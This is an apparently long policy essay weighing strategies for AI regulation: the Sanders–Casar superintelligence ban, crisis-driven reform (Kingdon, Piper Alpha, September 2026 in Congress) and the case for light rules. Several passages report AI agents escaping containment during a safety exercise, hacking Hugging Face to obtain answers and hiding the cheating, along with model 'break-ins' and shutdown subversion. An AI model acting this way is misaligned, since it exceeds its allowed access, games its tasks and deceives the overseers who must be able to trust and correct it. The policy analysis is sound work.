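Apart from its cruelty, the chapter argues that people who owe their position to the old order can use that position against the new one, so a ruler with weak foundations is in danger if he leaves them in place. An AI regulator is in a similar situation if it depends on the companies it regulates for both its test results and its idea of acceptable risk. The comparison is limited because a regulator in a democracy answers to legislators and courts, whom developers can lobby and petition, and cannot remove the old powers as Philip did.

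### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the most ambitious proposal so far to replace present AI safety practices. It would permanently ban systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, as well as systems that could work out and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

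Sanders and Casar also want an immediate pause in work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

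The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty" in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. This one statute would take the United States to the top three rungs of the ladder.

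The sponsors of a proposed ban on artificial superintelligence object mainly that AI companies have promised to stop in dangerous circumstances but nobody can hold them to it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an early September statement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Meta's promise to "stop development", OpenAI's to "halt further development" and Anthropic's to "pause the scaling" of its models if safeguards fell behind. It says none of the three had taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. Casar objected that companies were making commitments based on their own tolerance for risk, which "is not how this works in any other industry".

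They also point to harm that happens before release. In July, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide the cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to Sanders's office, so an incident report would have come only after the damage.

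In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who also writes for ControlAI, argues that governments should prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Some employees of the leading AI companies support Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban it. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. If Scholz is right, reformers have little to gain from cautious trial and error.

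Other advocates want to require approval before release, but not a permanent ban. *Safe before sale* (2023), written by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, bases its proposal on the US system for approving medicines, in which the developer has to supply the evidence of safety. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body the same year. Under these proposals, a company would have to meet a standard it did not write, and an official could refuse to approve a release. Under California's law, by contrast, a company could publish a permissive framework, follow it exactly, and release a model that its own safety staff considered dangerous.

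### Objections to the ban, and replies

The bill's wording suggests how hard it is to specify a regime from scratch. It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors said today's models can automate such research, so the bill would outlaw frontier models already in use. Casar, however, had said it would not pause all AI and he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. The definition of superintelligence also shifted within three weeks. The sponsors' first summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance, while reports on the introduced bill mention only those that exceed it.

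The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus opposed the plan on the day the sponsors announced it, because the ban was permanent and unilateral. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for some years. A temporary pause partly answers the objection that nobody knows the ideal regime, because legislators need only good reason to think that pausing is safer than continuing while they work it out.

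A pause in one country still faces the problem of the second best, since it may not improve safety if other countries continue. Cappelletti describes the possibility of China pressing ahead as one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions. The bill directs the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, a task Sanders compares to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev. But the domestic pause would start at once, whereas Reagan did not have to halt American weapons programmes before talks began.

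Replacement could also destroy routines that work. Most people who know how to test a frontier model work for developers or for evaluators that need the developers' cooperation, and a new department would have to recruit them or train its own. Legislators could also exploit the condition for ending the pause. Those hostile to AI could prolong the pause by keeping the department short of staff, while those eager to end it could press for minimal rules and produce the kind of hollow regulator that Andrews and colleagues describe.

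Advocates can answer that the department could keep the companies' tests and staff expertise while taking over the decision about acceptable risk. Britain did something comparable after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988, when it moved responsibility for offshore safety to a different regulator while the industry kept operating. Such a transfer would preserve much of what gradualists value, and the two sides would then disagree mainly about how soon companies should give up the final decision.

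Casar has since suggested a smaller measure, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He said in November that it would be an important priority in the next Congress and might attract Republican support. Congress could add such a ban without replacing the present rules. But Congress would first need to define recursive self-improvement, because the original bill uses the term once, as Reason notes, and never defines it.

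## The case for preparing reforms and passing them after a crisis

Some reformers think timing matters more than the choice between gradual and wholesale change. In their view, what legislators and companies will accept barely changes for years and then shifts within weeks, usually after a disaster. They therefore recommend drafting strong rules now, winning specialists over to them, and proposing them when something goes wrong. The economist Milton Friedman gave a well-known version of this advice in his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, where he wrote that when a crisis comes, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around".

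### Windows, bursts and junctures

The political scientist John Kingdon developed the idea in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on 247 interviews with people involved in American health and transport policy. He described three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem, perhaps because of an accident or a new statistic. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals and argue about them, often for years. The political stream consists of elections, changes of administration, lobbying and the public mood.

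A policy window opens when a change in the problem stream or the political stream makes officials receptive. A reform passes if someone joins all three streams (a recognised problem, a finished proposal and willing politicians) before the window closes. Some windows open on schedule, for example when a law expires or a new president takes office, while others follow unpredicted events. Most close quickly, because officials believe they have dealt with the matter or because attention moves elsewhere.

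In Kingdon's account, specialists discard most ideas long before a window opens, which makes it harder for radical proposals to benefit from one. The ideas that survive are technically workable, fit the specialists' values, and seem likely to be acceptable to politicians and the public. Kingdon also thought advocates had to spend years "softening up" the people whose support they would need. By this standard, a strong, fully drafted AI law is not ready if only a few campaigners have heard of it.

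In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain why policy stays stable for long periods and then changes suddenly. Congress can attend to only a few subjects at once, so it leaves most of them to small communities of officials, committee members and industry representatives. Each community keeps control as long as outsiders think well of its subject or ignore it. If the subject's reputation worsens, opponents take their case to courts, state governments and other committees, and each success attracts more critics. Policy then changes a great deal in a short time and settles into a new arrangement.

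Jones and Baumgartner later found the same pattern in government budgets. If yearly changes in spending followed a normal distribution, only about one in 370 would lie more than three standard deviations from the average. Real budgets contain many more changes of that size, and many more that are close to zero.

A burst of policy change can begin without a disaster. In Baumgartner and Jones's best-known example, the Atomic Energy Commission and a friendly congressional committee ran American nuclear power for decades. Critics gained influence from the late 1960s, and Congress abolished the commission in 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island.

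Scholars of institutions use the related term critical juncture, which Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen (2007) define as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. Path dependence then makes those choices hard to undo, so both strong and hasty laws passed in a crisis may last. Capoccia and Kelemen add that a critical juncture can end without any change.

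These theories are easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. If a reform passes, a historian can say the window was open, and if it fails, that the political conditions were missing. A campaigner needs to know beforehand which events will open a window and which reforms will then pass.

### Three crises compared

In 2026, Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, tried to answer that question for AI. It thinks international negotiations on AI are deadlocked and that only a significant disruption is likely to break the deadlock. It therefore examined how governments responded to the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic.

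The financial crisis changed the rules most. Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once, which gave their governments a common interest in acting, and regulators understood how trouble spread from one bank to another. The United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act. International regulators agreed on the Basel III standards for bank capital and began scoring the largest banks on the danger each poses to the whole financial system. A bank whose score crosses a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital.

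In May 2017 WannaCry, ransomware that locked victims' files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain afterwards centralised its response to cyberattacks. The National Cyber Security Centre was new, but its technical reputation gave it enough authority to coordinate that response. Very little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction or a procedure ready.

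Campaigners cannot assume that a more severe disaster will lead to better laws. COVID-19 was by far the deadliest of the three crises, with more than 7 million official deaths and estimates of excess deaths ranging from 19.2 million to 36.3 million, but it produced few lasting international rules or institutions. Governments argued about the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization had no enforcement powers. The recent Pandemic Agreement still leaves important matters non-binding, including how countries will share vaccines and pay for preparation. By contrast, a cyberattack with a cheap fix led to reform in Britain.

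According to Chatham House, four factors decide how much governance a crisis produces:

1. People see the event as a shared danger and not as an isolated failure.
2. Someone has the authority to act quickly, and others regard that authority as legitimate.
3. Legal powers, forums or emergency procedures already exist through which to act.
4. The main players have reasons to keep the reform going after the crisis has passed.

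The third factor is the biggest problem for anyone who plans to draft a strong bill and hold it until a crisis. Chatham House concludes that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but "rarely create them from scratch". Central banks and finance ministries already existed in 2008, and the Financial Stability Board, which now monitors risks to the world's financial system, succeeded the Financial Stability Forum. If, in the month after a disaster, Congress created a department to license AI models, the department would begin with no inspectors, tests or standards.

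Three cases picked for their variety cannot establish a general rule, and Chatham House was mainly interested in cooperation between countries, which is harder than passing a national law. But it sensibly recommends investing in AI safety institutes, networks for exchanging technical information, and frameworks that governments negotiate in advance. Gradualists would support most of this programme, but they would not rely on a crisis to complete it.

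### Piper Alpha

Safety regulation in a single industry is a closer comparison for a national AI law. The United States strengthened its drug regulation after disasters in 1937 and 1961, and Britain strengthened its offshore regulation after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988.

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea operated by Occidental Petroleum. On the evening of 6 July 1988, the night shift started a pump that the day shift had taken out of service for maintenance. A safety valve was missing from the pipework, and the paperwork recording this had not reached the night shift. Gas escaped and exploded. Neighbouring platforms kept pumping into the connected pipelines for some time, which fed the fire. The disaster killed 167 people, including two rescuers, and 61 of those on board survived.

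The government appointed Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, to hold a public inquiry. His report of November 1990 criticised the company's management of safety and the government's inspections. An inspector had visited the platform weeks before the fire and had not found the failings that led to it. The Department of Energy, which employed the inspectors, was also responsible for promoting oil production. The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. In April 1991 it moved responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the general regulator of workplace safety.

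The rules also changed. The old, largely prescriptive rules specified the equipment and procedures a platform needed, and inspectors checked for them. A platform could pass even if nobody had worked out how a gas fire might spread across it. Regulations made in 1992 instead required each operator to write a safety case, a document that identifies what could cause a major accident, estimates the risks, and argues that the operator has reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable. After a transition period, no operator could run a platform unless the HSE had accepted its safety case.

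Britain had a different offshore safety regulator and a different kind of rule within a few years of the disaster, as advocates of policy windows would expect, but most parts of the reform predated the disaster. The duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable came from the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which already applied offshore. Since 1984, the most hazardous chemical plants on land had had to send the HSE a written safety report, and Cullen drew on this requirement. The idea of transferring offshore safety to the HSE was also familiar. When an official committee under J. H. Burgoyne reviewed the subject in 1980, the majority favoured the Department of Energy, but two members dissented in favour of the HSE.

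The main novelty was the regulator's power to refuse. A chemical plant only had to submit its report, whereas an offshore operator needed the HSE's acceptance. Cullen's reform therefore tightened arrangements that Britain already accepted, although not all of them had applied to the oil industry. After an AI disaster, American legislators could similarly build on the EU's power to have a model withdrawn, which might by then have been in use for years.

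Piper Alpha also shows that the opportunity for reform after a crisis does not always pass quickly. Cullen's report came more than two years after the fire, and the safety case regulations took effect in May 1993, nearly five years after it. A public inquiry can keep attention on a subject for that long because it holds hearings and obliges ministers to respond to its findings. The delay did less harm offshore than it might in AI, because oil platforms in 1993 were much like those of 1988, while an AI inquiry of that length might report on models that nobody uses any more.

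### Washington in September 2026

The strategy was partly tested in the United States in September 2026. Break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that summer had unsettled the industry, and more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. On 7 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

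Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings before Coxon. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this time two senior colleagues still at Anthropic publicly supported much of what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were also asking for more government oversight.

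Congress already had proposals to consider. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act a year earlier. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, require developers to submit safety data, and bar them from deploying an advanced model without complying (CircleID, *US senators push for federal oversight of advanced AI systems*). On 15 September the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote, arguing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The same day John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, said he saw no AI measure close to a vote and pointed to other priorities.

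The next day Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass a much smaller bill. His AI Emergency Button Act would require every advanced model sold in the United States to have a "kill switch" controlled by the company, not the government. He asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a full vote if no senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the mandate was open-ended and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) adds that Paul offered a bipartisan study committee instead, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

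Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, made the last attempt on 29 September. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) described a bill he had announced in July, before the alarm reached its height, which combined mandatory government testing with voluntary incident reports. His September bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release. They would have 30 days to report an incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security. Both reporting deadlines are longer than California's, so the bill was weaker than existing state law on incident reporting, despite the board's strong powers over standards.

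Warner called the bill "as pared down as possible" and also asked for unanimous consent. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, wanted a role for "independent judges", and said a federal standard had to deal with the patchwork of state laws. He also warned against legislating hastily.

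Cruz was working on an AI safety bill with the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected the bill as early as the following week. A day later the negotiators were disagreeing again about how far it should go, according to Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. The draft would have given AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and given the government the power to block unsafe models. It would also have overridden state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quoted Cruz as saying that any committee vote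 would have to wait until after the election.

In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the proposals were present but the political conditions were missing. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said companies "can self-police", and the House was about to leave for six weeks. On 16 September, nine days after Coxon's resignation, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the election as "essentially shut".

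The number of proposals may itself have been an obstacle. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes several more bipartisan bills, none with enough support to advance. One, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require companies to publish frameworks, as California does, but would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Some safety advocates and Democrats opposed it because of the suspension. Legislators who wanted Congress to act had not agreed beforehand on what it should do, and preemption of state laws divided them as much as safety did.

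The only measure the government produced that month was the voluntary White House Accord, which Trump and the companies signed on the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill. Johnson pointed to the companies' statement of principles while declining to commit to legislation. The Accord built on the kinds of internal controls and reviews that companies already knew, much as Chatham House would have predicted. It probably also reduced the pressure for a law. If so, the alarm helped the weakest proposal at the expense of the stronger ones.

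Defenders of the strategy can fairly say that September brought a warning rather than a disaster, since no one had died. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Warner said in ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), and Senator Brian Schatz wanted the Senate to return early if AI caused a "catastrophic event". Three weeks is also a short time in which to judge the strategy. New regulation takes longer than emergency spending, even in a crisis that everyone recognises. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, Congress authorised money for the banks within weeks but did not pass the Dodd-Frank Act until July 2010.

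The next window is one of Kingdon's scheduled ones, because a new Congress convenes in January 2027. Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, found industry leaders preparing before the election for Democratic control. Democrats have mostly pressed for a stronger response than Republicans have, and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI if his party controls the House. Ninety-one percent of Americans also want safety guardrails for AI, according to a Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

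A new majority would choose the committee chairs and decide which bills come to a vote, but most legislation would still need 60 votes in the Senate, and the president could still veto it. A bill would therefore need support from Republicans such as Hawley, and probably from some who share Cruz's concern about state laws.

### Doubts about warning shots

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that a useful crisis will arrive. He compares campaigners who expect one to the French defence planners of the 1930s. German rearmament alarmed the planners into finishing the Maginot Line, a row of fortifications against the kind of attack they remembered, but the German army went around it in 1940.

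Leicht argues in part that safeguards may stop the smaller incidents that would have served as warnings. If ordinary criminals cannot get past a model's protections, the first people to succeed may belong to a determined, well-funded group, and the harm may be large. He also expects near misses to attract little political attention, but in September 2026 break-ins that did limited damage helped to put AI safety at the centre of national politics. That attention did not lead Congress to pass a safety law before the election.

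Even when AI contributes to a disaster, its role may not be obvious. An attack on a power grid looks much the same whether or not the hackers had help from a model, and investigators may find the connection only after legislators have passed a law on grid security. Leicht points out that serious discussion of a possible laboratory origin for COVID-19 began years after the outbreak. The summer's break-ins were easier to trace because the models belonged to companies that could examine their own records, though OpenAI was still slow to notice. If a model were stolen or openly released, there might be no such records.

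The public may also become concerned about a different problem. Leicht's examples are deepfakes and unemployment, which would involve other experts and interest groups. Something similar happened in September, when the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly have passed before the election concerned electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Leicht thinks the first shock matters most, because politicians take sides then and later events change fewer minds. If he is right, a law on electricity or deepfakes could make the next reform harder.

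The essay *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues against the hope that an alarming event will rescue campaigners. People can draw opposite conclusions from the same news, as Hawley and Trump did in September. Someone must persuade legislators beforehand that such incidents point to a general danger, which is much the same work as what Kingdon calls "softening up".

The usual reply is that these are arguments for preparing better. Leicht largely agrees, accepting that shocks can build support for good policy if people have prepared for them. He recommends that policy organisations get better at tracing harm back to AI while the public is still paying attention, and that safety advocates form alliances with unions and other groups whose issues might come up first. One could add the lesson from September, which is to settle the dispute over state laws before the next alarm.

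Preparation cannot remove the risk that a catastrophe comes before any survivable crisis. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each year brings a 20 percent chance of a serious but survivable AI crisis and a separate 5 percent chance of a catastrophe after which reform is impossible, and that the two never happen in the same year. If Congress passes the prepared law in half of the survivable crises, the chance that it passes before a catastrophe is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05), or about 67 percent. If better preparation raises the success rate to 90 percent, that chance rises to about 78 percent. It can never exceed 80 percent, because there is a 20 percent chance that the catastrophe comes before the first survivable crisis.

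Reformers can improve on that figure only by passing some of the law without a crisis. They can still try to do this after drafting a strong bill, and Hawley and Blumenthal introduced theirs months before the break-ins. Preparing for a crisis does harm if campaigners turn down a weaker law in a quiet year because they expect a stronger one after a disaster.

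## The case for keeping present rules light

A strict law that Congress passes in a crisis could stay in force long after people notice its faults. Defenders of light rules think the same is true of any strict AI law written in the next few years. Most accept some regulation, such as disclosure, incident reports or liability for harm. They object mainly to licensing and other powers to hold back a model, because they think governments do not yet know enough to use such powers well and would be slow to give them up.

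The case for light rules also rests on path dependence. When the White House was considering early access to frontier models for security agencies, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, objected that "government chokepoints expand if left unchecked". David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026 and now co-chairs his science and technology council, has the same worry about an industry body with voluntary standards. He called it a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). FINRA is the self-regulatory body that most American stockbrokers must join. Sacks would rather not start with voluntary standards because he expects them to become mandatory, which is the sequence Wildeford recommends.

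Some strict early rules have lasted. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made whole categories of nuclear information "born secret", meaning classified unless officials decided to release it. The category remains in American law eighty years later. Many people would call that a success, since they want nuclear weapons to spread slowly. The example supports the case for light rules only if the secrecy was a mistake.

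### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The social control of technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the "dilemma of control". When a technology is new, people can change it fairly cheaply but cannot predict how it will affect society. By the time they can see its effects, they have built businesses and habits around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. When a British royal commission studied motor cars in the 1900s, one of its main concerns was dust from untarred roads. Its members could hardly have planned for suburbs or a warming climate, and by the time these effects were obvious, whole cities depended on cars.

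People who stress how little is known tend to conclude that governments should wait. Juan Londoño, a technology analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, takes this view in *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He points out that no legislator thirty years ago foresaw online shopping or the many small businesses that now depend on the internet. Strict early rules might have prevented them without anyone knowing what had been lost.

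People who stress the loss of control conclude that governments should act while they still can. Adam Thierer, a critic of precautionary regulation quoted in the encyclopedia article *Collingridge dilemma*, complains that the dilemma has an "implicit solution", which is to control technologies while they are young. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2023) thinks the real question is when to regulate, not whether. With AI, there may be little time between too early and too late. Shen (2026) argues that AI worsens the dilemma because developers revise AI systems rapidly, the systems are opaque, and their failures can cascade.

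Rules face the same dilemma as technologies. Legislators can easily redesign a licensing system before it exists, but they learn how it works only after companies have planned around it and officials have built careers in it. Whether to wait therefore depends on which would be harder to undo, a bad rule or a bad technology.

Collingridge wanted people to make decisions that would be easy to correct if they turned out to be wrong, rather than rely on better prediction. For AI, that would favour laws that legislators can easily amend, but also models that developers can withdraw.

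### The value of keeping options open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a more exact version of the argument for waiting in 1974. They showed that an irreversible decision has a hidden drawback when useful information is on the way, because whoever makes it gives up the chance to use that information. They were writing about environmental decisions, such as whether to flood a valley for a dam. Defenders of light rules can apply the same reasoning to a law that nobody will be able to repeal.

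Suppose, with invented figures, that a licensing rule would cost 4 a year for ten years, and that there is an even chance that the models it covers are dangerous. The rule prevents harm worth 10 a year if they are dangerous and none if they are harmless. A test will show which they are in a year. The table compares each choice with never having the rule.

| Choice | If the models are dangerous | If they are harmless | Average |
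|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt a permanent rule now | +60 | −40 | +10 |
| Wait for the test, then adopt the rule only if they are dangerous | +54 | 0 | +27 |
| Adopt the rule now and repeal it if they are harmless | +60 | −4 | +28 |

If Congress could never repeal the rule, it should wait, risking a year of harm to avoid ten years of pointless cost if the models turned out to be harmless. If it could repeal the rule after a reassuring test, acting at once would be slightly better than waiting. Someone who opposes strict rules only because they are hard to remove therefore has a reason to accept one that expires automatically.

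The example assumes that society can absorb the harm and then stop it. Now suppose that, if the models are dangerous, the year without the rule also brings a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that causes a loss of 1,000 and that no later law can undo. Waiting then adds an average loss of 0.5 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 50, which turns its advantage of 17 over a permanent rule into a disadvantage of 33. With these figures, Congress does better by adopting the permanent rule at once if the chance of catastrophe exceeds 3.4 percent.

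So irreversibility can be an argument for either light or strict rules. A rule that costs too much every year is a serious loss, but people can usually amend it, even if that takes decades, whereas they cannot reverse a pandemic. A developer also cannot recall published weights, so anyone who wants to keep options open should be wary of publishing the weights of a model whose dangers are unknown. This weighs against Sacks's defense of open models.

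Waiting also has to produce information. In the example, one test settles the question for ten years, whereas a reassuring test of a real model is weak evidence about its successor. And legislators need to be able to act on bad news. In their July letter, AI company employees requested tools for slowing development, as Nolan (2026) describes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. These tools would restrict nobody at first, so a defender of light rules could support them. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, looks for measures of this kind in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* by Fist, Khan and colleagues.

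### Reason and Cato on narrow rules

The Reason Foundation, the libertarian organisation that publishes *Reason*, thinks California found roughly the right approach. Its paper *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for requiring disclosure and incident reports but not approval before release. This leaves companies free to experiment and lets legislators build rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". The reports would serve as the test in the example, and California would run it while it waits.

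The Foundation shares Brookings' worry that the reports could become boilerplate, since large developers must file quarterly summaries even when nothing has changed. It also worries about the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It says algorithms have often doubled in efficiency every 16 months, so developers can reach the same capability with less and less computing power. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about an eighth as many in four years, and the law would no longer cover it. This is drift, in which a rule loses its effect because it isn't updated as the world changes. Even supporters of narrow rules therefore have a reason to want regular revision.

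Reason Foundation wrote this soon after Newsom signed the law in 2025. Some of the harms that were hypothetical then have since occurred, so legislators who wait for demonstrated risks now have some to address. In September 2026, the sponsors of the main state laws called that summer's break-ins and other incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

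Cato's case against licensing draws on what happened to Anthropic in June 2026. The White House had just set up a review of frontier models that was supposed to be voluntary. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, recounts that when Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found the order so hard to apply that it shut both models down. Fable did not come back for weeks. Londoño calls the result a "licensing system in disguise". The Center for American Progress, a think tank on the other side of American politics, also describes it as de facto licensing.

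The episode is good evidence that a mild procedure can quickly become strict. Lawfare had described an earlier draft of the order as about as mild as a serious government response could be. But the export controls came from powers the government already had and could have used without the review. Officials were free to improvise because there was no clear statute.

Londoño reaches much the same conclusion. He considers a formal licensing system, like the one for medicines, deeply flawed, but thinks it would at least give public reasons for its decisions and allow appeals. He wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and limits what officials may do. When the White House decided in August to keep its testing criteria secret, Londoño argued in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026) that a secret framework was worse than none,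 because outsiders could not tell whether the tests were any good. He also wants any federal law to override state laws (Londoño, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, 2026).

Londoño was friendlier to the White House Accord, which the companies signed under the formal title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but says it left other questions unanswered. According to the Federation of American Scientists, such soft law is appealing because it is quick to draft and companies help to write it instead of fighting it. However, nobody can punish a company for ignoring it. For that reason, the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the Accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

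### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. It can protect established firms from newcomers. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly between American cities, admitted no new major airline between 1938 and 1978. Firms that already have a licence may welcome stricter requirements.

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He repeated the charge in late 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments and audits. Sacks called these "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top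 AI builders are telling us plainly*).

If complying with a law cost every developer $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03 percent of its revenue, which was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026. A startup with revenue of $50 million would spend 40 percent and might give up. The effect would be the same whether Anthropic was cynical or sincere, and Sacks has conceded that its motives may be ideological, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative media group.

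Advocates of stronger rules usually reply that the law can exempt small firms. Amodei says Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). SB 53's revenue threshold already does this, and would exempt the startup in the example from most of the law's duties.

Sacks doubts that such limits will hold. When a bill drafted by Anthropic began circulating in October with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, he warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He and the Reason Foundation expect fixed thresholds to fail in opposite ways. As computing gets cheaper, more small firms will cross the line, while better algorithms will let some dangerous models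 stay below it. A revenue threshold protects small firms more reliably, but it exempts those with dangerous models. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and alter. Legislators cannot fully answer both concerns, so they have to decide how much risk from small developers they will accept to protect competition.

Kahn thinks the effect on competition would be modest. Restaurants in San Francisco have to follow food safety and labour rules, which are probably easier for large chains, and the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. This shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but restaurant inspections are cheap and familiar, while frontier safety assessments are expensive and new. Sacks also expects China to pull ahead if American models have to wait for approval. Kahn's response to this is more convincing.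 He points out that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, so it does not always choose the lightest regulation.

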